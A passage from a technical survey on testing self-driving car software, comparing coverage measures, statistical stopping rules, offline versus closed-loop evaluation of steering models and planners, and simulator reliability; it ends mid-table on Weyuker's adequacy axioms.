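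The clustering settings have a similar effect. Under the published formulas, the radius within which two failures count as neighbours is nearly twice as large for 1,875 failures as for 125, if both sets span the same range. A larger radius tends to include more failures and merge separate groups.

The area of all tests, on the other hand, was unlikely to perform well in this experiment, because each lane-keeping sample contained 44% of the pool and most samples therefore probably covered nearly the same part of the map. A fairer experiment would draw equal-sized suites from narrow and wide regions of the map, let the share of failures vary at random, and count distinct faults.

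The map is still useful during testing because it shows untested gaps next to regions where the car fails, and a tester can put the next scenarios in those gaps. This helps with known weaknesses but gives little guidance about faults in unexplored parts of the map.

### The space that the car can reach

Much of what a sensor detects has no bearing on what the car should do next. *PhysCov* (Hildebrandt, von Stein and Elbaum, 2023) uses this to decide whether two test situations differ. Its measure combines the sensor readings with the region the car could physically reach from its current state, and treats anything outside that region as less relevant.

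In a simplified version, a sensor measures the distance to the nearest object in five directions, from left to right, and the car can reach points up to 20 metres away. We round each distance down to a multiple of five and write "clear" for any distance over 20 metres.

| Scene | Distances in metres | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| Van parked on the right | 60, 45, 32, 18, 7 | clear, clear, clear, 15, 5 |
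| Same van, other buildings | 80, 30, 41, 18, 7 | clear, clear, clear, 15, 5 |
| Same van, cyclist ahead | 60, 45, 12, 18, 7 | clear, clear, 10, 15, 5 |

The three scenes have only two distinct signatures between them, so the second scene adds nothing to coverage. At a higher speed, the car might reach 40 metres. The object at 32 metres in the first scene and the one at 30 metres in the second would then be within reach, and all three scenes would have different signatures. A fixed grid of weather and road types would not capture this effect of speed.

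Hildebrandt and colleagues evaluated PhysCov on two vehicles in two simulators and report a high positive correlation with the number of crashes found. Correlation with crashes is more relevant to driving than correlation with the share of altered images, because a crash is a failure of the whole vehicle. As with other proxies, though, the correlation is informative only for suites of equal size.

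Part of such a correlation could also arise because crashes themselves raise coverage. Just before a crash, the car is very close to an object, often at an angle that never occurs in a safe drive, so each crash may add new signatures. Researchers could check this by computing coverage only from the part of each drive before the car gets into trouble. Also, if the signature contains only distances, a clear evening with low sun is recorded the same way as noon, so the measure could miss failures that occur when the sun blinds a camera.

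### Scene graphs

A scene graph distinguishes a cyclist from a post, which distances alone don't. *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026) defines a scene graph as a pair (N, R), where N contains the objects in the scene and R the spatial relationships between them. For example, "cyclist, near, ahead of the car" and "van, near, right of the car" describe one scene with three objects and two relationships. A tester can count the distinct graphs in a suite, or check whether the suite contains a graph that a test specification requires.

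*S3C* (2024) applies scene graphs to coverage. It addresses two weaknesses of earlier measures, which often couldn't separate inputs that lead to different behaviour and whose results meant little to driving experts. A graph is easy to interpret, since a tester can see that no test had a pedestrian between two parked cars. But separating inputs well is a different achievement from showing that suites with higher coverage contain more failures. PhysCov has a reported correlation with crashes in its favour, while the case for S3C rests on how well the graphs distinguish and explain situations. (Sebastian Elbaum worked on both measures, and on DeepManeuver.)

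The graph's level of detail matters as much as it did for clusters of failures. If the graph records exact distances, every frame counts as new and coverage rises with each one. If it records only which objects are present, a cyclist in front of the car and a cyclist behind it count as the same scene.

Mühlenstädt and Bause built more elaborate graphs to compare two sets of traffic scenes. They link road users who follow each other, drive in neighbouring lanes or approach from opposite directions, and omit links that a short chain of others already implies. They then search each graph for 18 hand-written patterns, such as a line of cars at an intersection, and compare how often each pattern occurs in the two sets.

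They used 17,000 real scenes from Argoverse 2, recorded in six American cities, and 2,050 scenes from the CARLA simulator. The table shows the share of scenes that contain a pattern.

| Pattern | Argoverse | CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| One car following another, with no others nearby | 31.8% | 42.3% |
| Oncoming traffic at an intersection | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| Car ahead leaves the lane at an intersection | 8.2% | 0.3% |

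The last gap is serious because a car ahead that moves out of the lane can uncover a stationary vehicle that the following car could not see. A simulated suite like this one would rarely test that. Mühlenstädt and Bause also looked for gaps in speed coverage within a pattern. They flagged a speed range if it made up at least 0.5% of the real data and its share of the simulated data was less than 15% of its share of the real data. In one common pattern, neighbouring cars travelling at 12 to 15 metres per second were scarce in the simulation.

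They report an overall coverage of 62%, which seems to mean that 62% of the road users belong to at least one pattern. If so, the figure measures how much of the traffic fits the 18 patterns, not how thoroughly a suite tests a car. Some of their other figures are harder to use, because the largest gaps in pairs of patterns involve overtaking, merging and crossing, none of which appears in their list of 18. They also didn't run a driving system, so the study doesn't show whether filling the gaps would reveal failures.

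Researchers can take the list of situations from accident research instead of writing their own. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) uses 95 types of conflict from a large American study of everyday driving, such as rear-end conflicts and turns across another car's path. People label some scenes of about ten seconds, and a vision-language model trained on those scenes labels more. A small, fast model is then trained to predict the labels from features that the car's perception system has already computed.

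Reusing those features saves computing time, but the coverage report could then omit situations in which the perception model fails. For example, if the model doesn't register cyclists in low sun, the features may contain no trace of them. Scene graphs that another network builds from camera images have a similar problem. Simulated scenes avoid it because the simulator stores the position of every object.

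### Coverage of a learned image space

For a large set of unlabelled images, a tester can let a network find the features. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to a few numbers and rebuilds it from them. Images that look alike should get similar numbers. The compressed space is called a manifold. With d numbers per image and k ranges for each number, their measure is

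coverage = (distinct cells that contain a test image) / kᵈ.

Each range is chosen to contain an equal share of the training images. Two numbers with three ranges each give nine cells. Five test images in cells (1,1), (1,1), (1,2), (3,2) and (3,3) would cover four of the nine, or 44%. Byun and colleagues used seven numbers with five or six ranges each, which gives 78,125 or 279,936 cells, so 10,000 images could cover at most 12.8% or 3.6% of the cells, respectively.

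They tested the measure on natural Udacity frames, which is valuable because much of the evidence on coverage comes from altered images. They trained three steering networks on 27,046 frames and took test frames from a separate set of 55,262, recorded in different circumstances. They went through the test frames in random order and kept each one that filled a new cell. The table shows the share of selected frames on which the network failed.

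| Network | Random | Manifold, 5 ranges | Manifold, 6 ranges | Least certain first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 16.0% | 34.5% | 46.7% | 65.6% |
| Network-in-Network | 17.4% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 78.3% |
| ResNet-32 | 17.1% | 30.9% | 40.0% | 55.7% |

Selecting for manifold coverage produced a much higher failure rate than random selection for all three networks. Byun and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the training and test recordings, which favors measures that select for novelty. Another likely reason is that random selection picks many near-identical video frames, which selection by cell skips.

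Manifold coverage didn't have this advantage on other images. It did about as well as random selection on small photographs and worse on handwritten digits, where about 7% of the images it selected were failures, compared with 11% of those selected at random.

The last column shows a method that ignores coverage and picks the frames on which the network is least certain. It found the most failures for all three steering networks, and adding a coverage requirement lowered the number. But these failures may come from only a few faults. For Network-in-Network, retraining on 1,000 of the least certain frames gave an average steering error of 0.041, slightly worse than the 0.039 from 1,000 random frames. The method also only ranks frames that a tester already has, so the tester can't use it to check whether the collection lacks snow.

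Manifold coverage has a related limit, because its cells come from the training images. A snowy frame must go into an existing cell, perhaps together with overexposed summer roads, so full coverage wouldn't prove that the suite contains snow.

### Simulations that generate their own scenes

The measures so far assume that a test contains what the tester asked for. World models, which are neural networks that generate the surroundings as the car drives, make this less certain. A request for a pedestrian on a rainy night may produce a dry afternoon with no pedestrian. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, therefore keep separate accounts of the conditions that the tester requested, those that occurred, and those that occurred in at least one valid run:

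realised coverage = (requested conditions that occurred) / (requested conditions)

valid coverage = (requested conditions with a valid run) / (requested conditions).

Suppose a tester requests ten conditions and eight occur, but two of the eight appear only in runs with an obvious defect, such as a car appearing from nowhere. Realised coverage is then 80% and valid coverage is 60%. Cui and colleagues also check for duplicates, so that ten versions of the same collision aren't counted as ten separate discoveries.

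In the largest test, a generator called WorldDreamer produced camera images while one of two driving planners, UniAD or VAD, steered. The test used 360 requests based on six descriptions, including cyclists in fog at dawn and a lane closed for construction. Of the 360 requests, 304 (84%) produced a complete run and the other 56 produced a partial one.

| Planner | Complete runs of 5 seconds | Complete runs of 7.5 seconds |
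|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 84 of 90 | 58 of 90 |
| VAD | 90 of 90 | 72 of 90 |

Counting requests would have overstated the evidence, especially for longer drives. In one group of UniAD runs, the planner never responded. However, the figure of 304 mainly shows that the software completed the runs. Cui and colleagues didn't evaluate visual realism here, so the figure doesn't prove that the foggy dawns contained recognisable fog or cyclists. It also isn't a count of planner failures.

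An experiment by Cui and colleagues with a traffic simulator shows why validity matters. Of 1,219 events that looked dangerous, 690 (57%) were artefacts, such as an emergency stop at a broken edge of the map. They then selected 100 events by different rules.

| Selection rule | Coverage | Valid failures | Artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage only | 0.243 | 17 | 58 |
| Risk only | 0.092 | 100 | 0 |
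| WM-Cov | 0.229 | 99 | 0 |

When items were chosen for coverage alone, more than half the selection was artefacts, because artefacts are often unusual and so fill new cells. WM-Cov avoided them with little loss of coverage. Its zero in the last column is largely expected, though, because the rule penalises the same artefact labels that the evaluation counts.

### When to stop testing

A coverage measure can also tell a tester when to stop, as *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) notes. With a grid, testing could end once every cell contains a test. An open-ended generator has no such natural end, so WM-Cov's rule looks at what recent runs have added. Testing may stop if, over the last w runs,

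- valid coverage has grown by less than a set amount,
- fewer than a set number of new kinds of valid failure have appeared, and
- the uncertainty interval for the probability of failure is narrow enough.

The share of artefacts must also be low, and no required condition may still be missing. The tester chooses w and the limits.

On an artificial collection of runs, WM-Cov reached its stopping point after 66 runs. Selection by coverage alone took 109 runs and included artefacts, but it ended with higher valid coverage. An early stop is therefore partly a decision to accept less coverage, but it can also happen by chance. If a kind of failure occurs in 1% of runs, a window of 20 runs has an 82% chance of missing it.

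The rule also needs reliable labels. Cui and colleagues checked 141 events, and the labels agreed in only 41% of cases. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.28. The labels for artefacts matched perfectly, and most disagreements were about what counts as a duplicate. The number of new kinds of failure depends on that decision, so two careful testers could stop testing at different times.

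The third condition also has a statistical problem. WM-Cov gives priority to risky runs that add coverage, so the share of failures among the selected runs doesn't estimate how often the car fails in the whole family of scenarios. A tester would need a separate random sample to estimate that rate.

### Estimating what has not yet appeared

A random sample also contains information about situations that it lacks. If almost every new drive brings a situation of a new kind, many kinds must remain unseen. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, makes this precise:

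probability that the next drive is of a new kind ≈ f₁ / n,

where n is the number of drives and f₁ the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once.

Suppose we remove one of the n drives from the record and treat it as the next drive. The remaining drives include none of its kind if that kind occurred only once, which is true of f₁ of the n drives. The fraction f₁/n therefore estimates the probability that the next drive will be of a new kind.

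Suppose a tester records 1,000 random drives, sorts each by its most difficult situation and finds 40 kinds that occurred only once. The chance that the next drive is of a new kind is about 40/1,000, or 4%. After 4,000 drives, 20 kinds have occurred only once, so the estimate is 0.5%. At that rate, a fleet making 10,000 drives a day would still meet a kind of situation missing from the recordings on about 50 drives a day.

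A related formula estimates how many kinds are missing. If f₁ kinds occurred exactly once and f₂ exactly twice, there are probably at least f₁²/(2f₂) unseen kinds. With 40 kinds seen once and 20 seen twice, the formula gives 1,600/40 = 40 unseen kinds. Ecologists use such formulas to estimate how many species a survey has missed. Marcel Böhme applied the idea to software testing in a 2018 paper that Neelofar and Aleti cite for their diversity measure.

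The estimate is easy to misuse with driving data. If the tester counts video frames instead of drives, almost every situation appears in dozens of neighbouring frames, so hardly any occurs exactly once and the estimate falls to nearly zero without any more driving. The estimate also depends on how the tester defines a kind. If the definition includes the exact position of every car, all 1,000 drives are unique and the estimate is 100%.

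The drives must also be a random sample of the driving that the tester wants to know about. Drives in Arizona are little help in estimating how often new situations will occur in Norway, and a suite built to fill a grid isn't a random sample. Even a correct estimate measures only how often unseen situations will occur, not how dangerous they are.

### A run of tests without failure

Suppose a car completes n randomly chosen drives without failing. If its true probability of failure per drive is p, and the drives are independent, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for p at 95% confidence:

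p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 drives without failure, the car probably fails on fewer than 0.3% of drives. It may have no faults at all, but a fleet that makes 10,000 drives a day could still have 20 failures a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million drives without a failure, and fatal accidents would require far more. Mühlenstädt and Bause describe an argument by Wachenfeld and Winner that proving a car safer than human drivers on real roads would take billions of kilometres.

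The limit applies only to the version of the software that the tester drove. Retraining can create new faults, so strictly speaking the count starts again with each new model. The limit also covers only failures that the oracle recognises, and simulated drives support a claim about real roads only as far as the simulator is accurate.

Coverage suites deliberately include more rare conditions than real traffic does, so their raw failure rate is misleading. A tester can correct for this by weighting each condition by how common it is:

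p = Σ w_c · p_c,

where w_c is the share of real driving under condition c and p_c the failure rate there. Suppose a car fails on 0.1% of clear drives, 1% of rainy ones and 10% of foggy ones, and these make up 90%, 9% and 1% of real driving. The overall rate is 0.28%. A suite with equal numbers of each would show 3.7%.

The same breakdown shows that a run without failures may provide little evidence about a rare condition. If only six of the 1,000 successful drives had low sun, the upper limit on the failure rate in low sun is 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or 39%. A car that fails on 39% of such drives would still have a 5% chance of completing all six without a failure.

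## From prediction errors to driving failures

A wrong steering angle or a missed pedestrian becomes a driving failure only if it makes the car do something dangerous. Much of the evidence on coverage, surprise and mutants comes from counting errors on fixed images, so its value for driving depends on how well those errors predict driving failures.

### Why one bad frame may do no harm

A driving system can tolerate an isolated perception error at several points. A tracker can bridge a few missed frames, as it did in the stop-sign attacks. Lidar may detect a pedestrian that the camera missed. Many errors also don't affect the planner. For example, omitting a car parked behind a wall from the scene description may not change the planned path.

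A steering model has no tracker or planner and relies on feedback to correct its errors. After a bad command, the next image shows that the car is slightly off course, and a good model steers back.

Feedback can also make errors grow. Guan, Liu and colleagues explain in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) that a model that strays from the expert's path may enter situations that are rare in its training data, where it is more likely to err again.

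Tracking can magnify small errors too. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, built a driving system that estimates an object's speed from its last two detected positions. With 20 lidar readings a second, the positions are 0.05 seconds apart, so a box that jumps forward 20 centimetres adds 0.2 / 0.05 = 4 metres per second to the estimate. A parked car could therefore appear to be moving at that speed, even though an ordinary detection score would count both boxes as correct.

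### A brief error and a constant one

In this invented example, a car drives along a straight road at 10 metres per second, and its steering model receives 20 images a second. The front and rear wheels are 2.7 metres apart. If the front wheels are off by a small angle δ (in radians) for t seconds and nothing corrects the error, the car moves sideways by about

y = v² · δ · t² / (2L),

where v is the speed and L the distance between the axles.

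The first model turns the wheels 10 degrees too far on one frame, which swings the car round by about 1.9 degrees. It then steadily straightens the car over the next second. The second model steers half a degree too far to the right on every frame. The third is also off by half a degree, but alternates between right and left. The table covers three seconds, or 60 frames, and lists the errors an offline test would record. The last column shows what happens on the road.

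| Steering error | Mean absolute error | RMSE | Sum of errors | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° once | 0.17° | 1.29° | 10° | 0.16 m |
| 0.5° right, every frame | 0.50° | 0.50° | 30° | 1.5 m |
| 0.5° right and left in turn | 0.50° | 0.50° | 0° | 0.02 m |

The first model has the worst RMSE, although it hardly leaves the centre of its lane. The second model leaves its lane and the third drives almost perfectly, but neither RMSE nor the mean absolute error distinguishes them.

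The second model would do better if it steered back towards the centre when it drifted. If it corrected by one degree for every metre off centre, it could settle half a metre to the right, where the correction cancels the bias. A recording of a human who stays near the centre has no frames that would show whether the model steers back.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, proposed an offline measure that lets opposite errors cancel:

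(1/n) · Σᵢ | Σₜ (aᵢ₊ₜ − âᵢ₊ₜ) · vᵢ₊ₜ |.

Here a is the correct angle, â is the model's angle, and v is the speed. The inner sum adds up the errors over a short stretch of driving, as in the fourth column of the table, and gives more weight to errors at high speed.

"On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models" (Codevilla et al., 2018) compares several offline measures with how well a varied set of trained steering models drove in the CARLA simulator. Prediction error was only weakly correlated with driving quality, and two models with the same error could drive very differently. The best offline measures correlated with driving quality more than 60% better than mean squared error did. Adding images from cameras facing 30 degrees left and right to the validation data also improved the correlation, perhaps because these images resemble what a car sees once it has gone off course.

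### Three steering models tested both ways

Ul Haq and colleagues compared offline and closed-loop testing in two studies, both using PreScan, a commercial driving simulator. The first study used 50 random scenarios and two models from the Udacity contest, Chauffeur and Autumn. Autumn first computes how parts of the image have moved between frames. The second study, in 2021, added a third contest model, Komanda, and used 90 scenarios that together cover every pair of attribute values.

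In the offline tests, the models predicted steering angles for images labelled with the correct angles, and a scenario counted as unsafe if the mean absolute error reached 2.5 degrees. In the closed-loop tests, each model steered the car, and the limit was a deviation of about one metre from the centre of the lane. This is stricter than the 1.5 metres the researchers usually use for a safety violation. The table shows the 2021 results.

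| Result | Autumn | Chauffeur | Komanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe in both tests | 13 | 18 | 13 |
| Unsafe only in closed loop | 40 | 57 | 53 |
| Unsafe in both tests | 36 | 15 | 23 |
| Unsafe only offline | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Offline testing missed many of the scenarios in which the models drove unsafely: 53% for Autumn, 79% for Chauffeur and 70% for Komanda. In one scenario, the prediction error stayed below one degree on every frame, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of the lane. The rank correlation between offline error and distance from the centre was below 0.5 for all three models.

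In the first study, offline testing missed 48% of Autumn's unsafe scenarios and 41% of Chauffeur's. Chauffeur's figure nearly doubled in 2021 with the same simulator and limits. The percentages therefore depend heavily on the choice of scenarios.

Large offline errors were a much more reliable sign of danger. All 48 in the first study coincided with unsafe driving, as did 74 of 76 in the second. Ul Haq and colleagues therefore overstate the result slightly when they say that large errors "always" led to severe violations. Both exceptions were close to the limits, and the researchers attribute them to short roads that ended before the car had drifted far enough to exceed them. But the models drove unsafely in 224 of the 270 runs in 2021, so 76 runs picked at random would have included about 63 unsafe ones.

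### How much of the gap comes from feedback

Ul Haq and colleagues attribute the missed violations to small errors that accumulate, which only closed-loop testing can reveal. This is surely part of the explanation, but they also compare an average from offline testing with a maximum from closed-loop testing. Suppose a drive has 400 frames, and the model is 10 degrees off on the 40 frames that show a bend and has no error on the rest. The average error is one degree, so the drive passes offline, but the car leaves the lane in the bend. A tester who looked at the worst two seconds of the offline results would have noticed the problem.

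The offline limit may also be too high. The researchers calculated the steering error that would take a car at 30 km/h one metre off course in 2.7 seconds, a cautious estimate of a driver's reaction time. Their answer of 2.5 degrees assumes the car travels in a straight line at that angle to the lane. If the angle is that of the front wheels, the car follows a curve instead and, by the formula above, ends up about four metres off course. An error of 0.6 degrees would then be enough to move it one metre. They found no documentation of the unit of Udacity's angles and adopted the interpretation of Tian and colleagues. They report that halving the limit changed the counts but not the conclusion.

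The three models also drove poorly in PreScan, with only 14 to 18 safe drives out of 90, so the results may not carry over to a model that rarely fails. Schreier and colleagues mention a later replication that used an improved method and found a closer relationship between the two kinds of test.

Ul Haq and colleagues also searched for conditions under which offline testing could replace closed-loop testing. Their best rule, which applied to Chauffeur on certain straight roads, correctly predicted agreement between the two only 71% of the time. They concluded that offline results can't be used to reduce closed-loop testing. However, they consider offline tests sufficient for a model that only warns the driver, because its outputs don't move the car.

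### Eight planners on two benchmarks

Recent end-to-end systems output a path, and offline scores for paths have become more sophisticated. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses published results from two benchmarks to test whether the newer scores predict driving performance better.

NAVSIM, the offline benchmark, takes a recorded scene and asks the planner for a path covering the next four seconds. It checks the path against the recorded traffic, which doesn't react. The total score is

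NC · DAC · (5 · TTC + 2 · C + 5 · EP) / 12.

NC measures whether the car avoids at-fault collisions, and DAC measures whether it stays on drivable ground. TTC measures the time left before a possible collision, C measures comfort, and EP measures progress along the route.

Bench2Drive tests planners in closed loop on 220 short routes in CARLA. Its driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each violation. For example, the factor for hitting a vehicle is 0.6, so a planner that completes 80% of a route and hits one vehicle scores 48.

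The researchers found eight planners with complete results on both.

| Planner | NAVSIM total | Progress | Collision score | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 78.8 | 97.8 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 78.7 | 98.3 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 81.9 | 98.5 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 81.8 | 98.1 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 82.3 | 98.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 84.3 | 99.5 | 66.8 |
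| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 88.6 | 98.5 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 91.3 | 98.6 | 83.0 |

The NAVSIM total had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with the driving score, compared with 0.83 for progress alone and 0.45 for the collision score. The older offline measure, the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path, correlated much more weakly. Wang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.36 for seven planners, though the figures they list give about −0.14. A good distance measure would have a correlation close to −1, since a smaller distance should mean better driving. Wang and colleagues also cite work by Li and colleagues in which a simple network achieved very low path errors using only the car's own speed and acceleration, without any view of the road.

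The two benchmarks rank some planners differently. DriveSuprim is first on NAVSIM but second in closed loop on Bench2Drive, and SafeDrive drops from third to fifth. Wang and colleagues say SafeDrive dropped because its caution led to penalties for slow driving. Their own data make this doubtful, since SafeDrive has the third-highest progress score, ahead of two planners that beat it in closed loop. They also say they used a version of the driving score that leaves out penalties for low speed.

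### What eight planners can show

With eight planners, a correlation of 0.90 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.55 to 0.98. The intervals for progress and the collision score overlap widely, so the data don't establish that progress is the better predictor. The collision scores also lie within 1.7 points of each other, which leaves little variation to correlate with other measures.

Part of the high correlation comes from the three planners at the bottom of both rankings. Among the other five, the correlation is only 0.6. NAVSIM seems to separate weak planners from strong ones, but it is less reliable for choosing between two strong ones.

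Repeated runs of the same model can differ by about five points in driving score, and most of the published scores come from a single run. Hydra-NeXt and VADv2 are 2.3 points apart, so another run could reverse their order. Wang and colleagues also found that several simpler formulas, including the sum of DAC and EP, gave the same correlation of 0.90. Eight rankings may be too few to show which formula is best.

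The planners also differ in their networks, sensors and training data. Wang and colleagues cite a study by the driverless taxi operator Waymo in which offline error and closed-loop failures followed a regular curve within one family of models but not across families. Offline scores may therefore be more useful for comparing two versions of the same planner than Wang and colleagues' results suggest.

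The study also ranks planners rather than test suites. Every planner was tested on the same NAVSIM scenes, and the correlation of 0.90 shows only that planners that drove better tended to score higher on those scenes. If NAVSIM contained no scenes with low sun and all eight planners failed in low sun, the suite would miss a serious fault in every planner, but the ranking would not change. To evaluate suites, researchers would have to test the same planner on different sets of scenes and count the driving faults that each set predicts.

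### Scoring detections by their effect on the plan

Average precision, the usual score for an object detector, gives a missed pedestrian in the car's path the same weight as one far behind it. Planner-centric metrics instead measure how much the detector's errors change what a planner would do.

Philion and colleagues proposed the best-known one, planning KL-divergence (PKL), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020). They trained a neural planner on about 1.2 million recorded vehicle paths. Given the objects around the car, it predicts a probability for each position the car might occupy at later moments. The score compares its predictions for the true objects with those for the detected ones:

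PKL = Σ over future moments of Σₓ p(x) · ln( p(x) / q(x) ),

where p(x) is the probability of position x given the true objects, and q(x) the probability given the detected objects. As *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) explains, a perfect detector scores 0, and the predictions reach up to four seconds ahead.

A simplified example has a single future moment and two possible positions for the car, before a pedestrian crossing and beyond it. With a pedestrian on the crossing, the planner gives a 90% probability that the car will be before the crossing. If the detector misses the pedestrian, this falls to 10%, and the PKL is 0.9 · ln 9 + 0.1 · ln(1/9) = 1.76. If the detector instead misses a parked vehicle behind the car, the probability might fall from 90% to 88%, for a PKL of 0.002. Average precision would count each error as one missed object.

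*The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) compared PKL with average precision for three detectors on nuScenes, a public driving dataset. Both scores ranked the detectors in the same order overall, but PKL varied much more with the car's motion. For one detector, PKL was 0.13 when the car stood still and 1.35 when it moved slowly, while average precision changed only from 0.49 to 0.51. The planner also had no route information, so its prediction of which way the car would turn at a junction was only a guess.

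*Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) presents a later score meant to catch dangerous errors that PKL misses. In one example, the car should brake gently behind another vehicle, but perception errors make it brake abruptly, changing the jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) from −0.72 to −76.4 metres per second cubed.

### Does planner-centric scoring predict driving better?

Schreier and colleagues tested this with 16 lidar detectors (eight designs, each saved halfway through training and at the end). They connected each detector to the same tracker, planner and controller and ran the full system on 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres in CARLA. Their planner-centric scores were the average and final distance between the path planned from true objects and the path planned from detected ones. They didn't test PKL itself. The table shows the strength of the correlation (Pearson's, which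 measures how close the relationship is to a straight line) with the driving score and the number of collisions.

| Offline score | Driving score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes detection score | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Average precision | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Average distance between paths | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Average precision adjusted for direction | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Final distance between paths | 0.70 | 0.65 |

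The nuScenes score, which combines average precision with the accuracy of position, size, direction and speed, correlated best with driving outcomes. The planner-centric scores correlated less well, especially with collisions. Giving nearby objects more weight in average precision raised its correlation with collisions to 0.955 but lowered its correlation with the driving score.

Planner-centric scores may do worse because a change of path isn't always dangerous. Swerving half a metre into an empty lane counts the same as swerving towards a cyclist by that distance, and averaging over whole drives hides a few critical moments. But the gap in the first column is small for a sample of only 16 detectors, and pairs of them share a design. All the detectors also used the same planner, and a different one might respond to different errors.

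These correlations are higher than those for steering models, but Schreier and colleagues computed the offline scores from logs of each detector's own drives, so the scores already reflected the situations its errors had led to. A fixed recording would not include those situations, so scores computed from it might correlate less strongly with driving performance. The simulator also gave the system lane positions and traffic-light states directly, which removed other possible causes of failure.

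### Simulators with inconsistent results

Closed-loop tests can also be flaky, meaning that the same test can give different results. In principle, a simulator started with the same settings and random seed should produce the same drive every time. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), Osikowicz and colleagues found that a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA were potentially flaky, and traced this to causes such as bugs and the rendering engine. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) also lists physics calculations and concurrency as causes. With concurrency, parts of a program run at the same time and may finish in a different order.

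*Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports a much lower rate of 1% to 5%, depending on how the researchers defined a failing test. They discarded the flaky tests, which makes the dataset tidier but may remove drives in which the car only just avoids a crash, because a tiny variation can change the result of those drives.

Running each test once can also miss faults. If a fault causes a crash in 20% of runs of a scenario, a single run misses it 80% of the time. A tester needs 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a crash. Two suites with the same scenarios could therefore appear to differ in effectiveness by chance.

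*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) discusses combining several simulators and trusting the results on which they agree. This should reduce false alarms, but it also misses some real failures. If two simulators each reproduce a real failure 80% of the time, independently, both will reproduce it only 64% of the time. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) repeats a study of a pedestrian-detection system in a second simulator, which is also a way to check whether a finding depends on the simulator.

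### From the simulator to the road

Simulated images differ from camera images in texture and detail. To measure how this affects the models' errors, Ul Haq and colleagues generated 100 sunny scenarios and matched 92 of them to stretches of the Udacity recording with similar steering angles. They compared each model's average error on the simulated and real images and called the results consistent if the errors differed by at most 2.5 degrees.

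| Model | Error on the whole real recording | Average difference, simulated and real | Consistent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 0.9° | 0.7° | 95.6% |
| Komanda | 1.0° | 0.6° | 96.7% |
| Chauffeur | 1.4° | 2.0° | 66.3% |

They concluded that simulated images are a reliable substitute for real ones. But the tolerance they allowed is wide. It is almost twice Chauffeur's error on the real recording, and an even larger multiple of the others' errors. Chauffeur's average difference between real and simulated images is also larger than its error on the real recording, and in every inconsistent pair it did worse on the simulated images. The researchers suggest that it was fitted too closely to the texture of real photographs. Some of its failures in PreScan may therefore be due to the computer graphics.

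The matched scenes were also all sunny, so they can't show whether simulated fog or snow has the same effect as real fog or snow. Testers depend on simulation most in those conditions.

Traffic is another source of differences. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DriveE2E*, argue that hand-written CARLA scenarios don't reflect real traffic patterns. They rebuilt 15 Beijing intersections in the simulator and filled them with 800 traffic scenes from 100 hours of roadside video. The other road users follow their recorded paths and don't react to the car under test. If the car brakes earlier than the original driver did, the vehicle behind may run into it, although a real driver would have slowed down.

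Yu and colleagues chose replay because simulating how so many road users react would be slow and current models of their behaviour can be unstable. They also discarded scenes with low quality scores, which depended partly on whether the road users obeyed the traffic rules. This may have removed some of the scenes most likely to reveal a fault, such as those in which a cyclist runs a red light.

Comparisons with physical vehicles are the most direct check. Ul Haq and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Sotiropoulos and colleagues in which simulation revealed most of the bugs found in outdoor tests of a robot, and several that the outdoor tests could not have detected. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) examines how results transfer between virtual and physical testing of self-driving cars. It focuses on failures of the whole vehicle, such as leaving the road, because testers can't tell in advance how small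 prediction errors will lead to such failures.

### The cost of letting the model drive

Schreier and colleagues evaluated one detector offline in about four minutes, while a closed-loop evaluation took three days on one graphics card, about 1,000 times as long. The offline time excludes data collection.

Comparing many test suites in closed loop can take less computing time than this suggests, because suites can share scenarios. A researcher could run 1,000 scenarios once, record which ones failed and then draw 500 different suites of 100 scenarios from the results. At half an hour per scenario, this would take 500 hours, or about three weeks on one machine. Running each scenario 14 times to catch intermittent crashes would take about 290 days, or two weeks on 20 machines.

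## What a good measure of test effectiveness must satisfy

An adequacy criterion is a rule for deciding whether testing may stop, such as a requirement that the tests run every branch of the program at least once. *Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy* (Weyuker, 1986) proposed eight axioms for such criteria. A score such as neuron coverage becomes an adequacy criterion once a tester sets a minimum for it.

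### Weyuker's axioms and learned models

| Axiom | What it requires | Does it suit learned driving models? |
|---|---|---|
| Applicability | Every program has some adequate suite | Yes |
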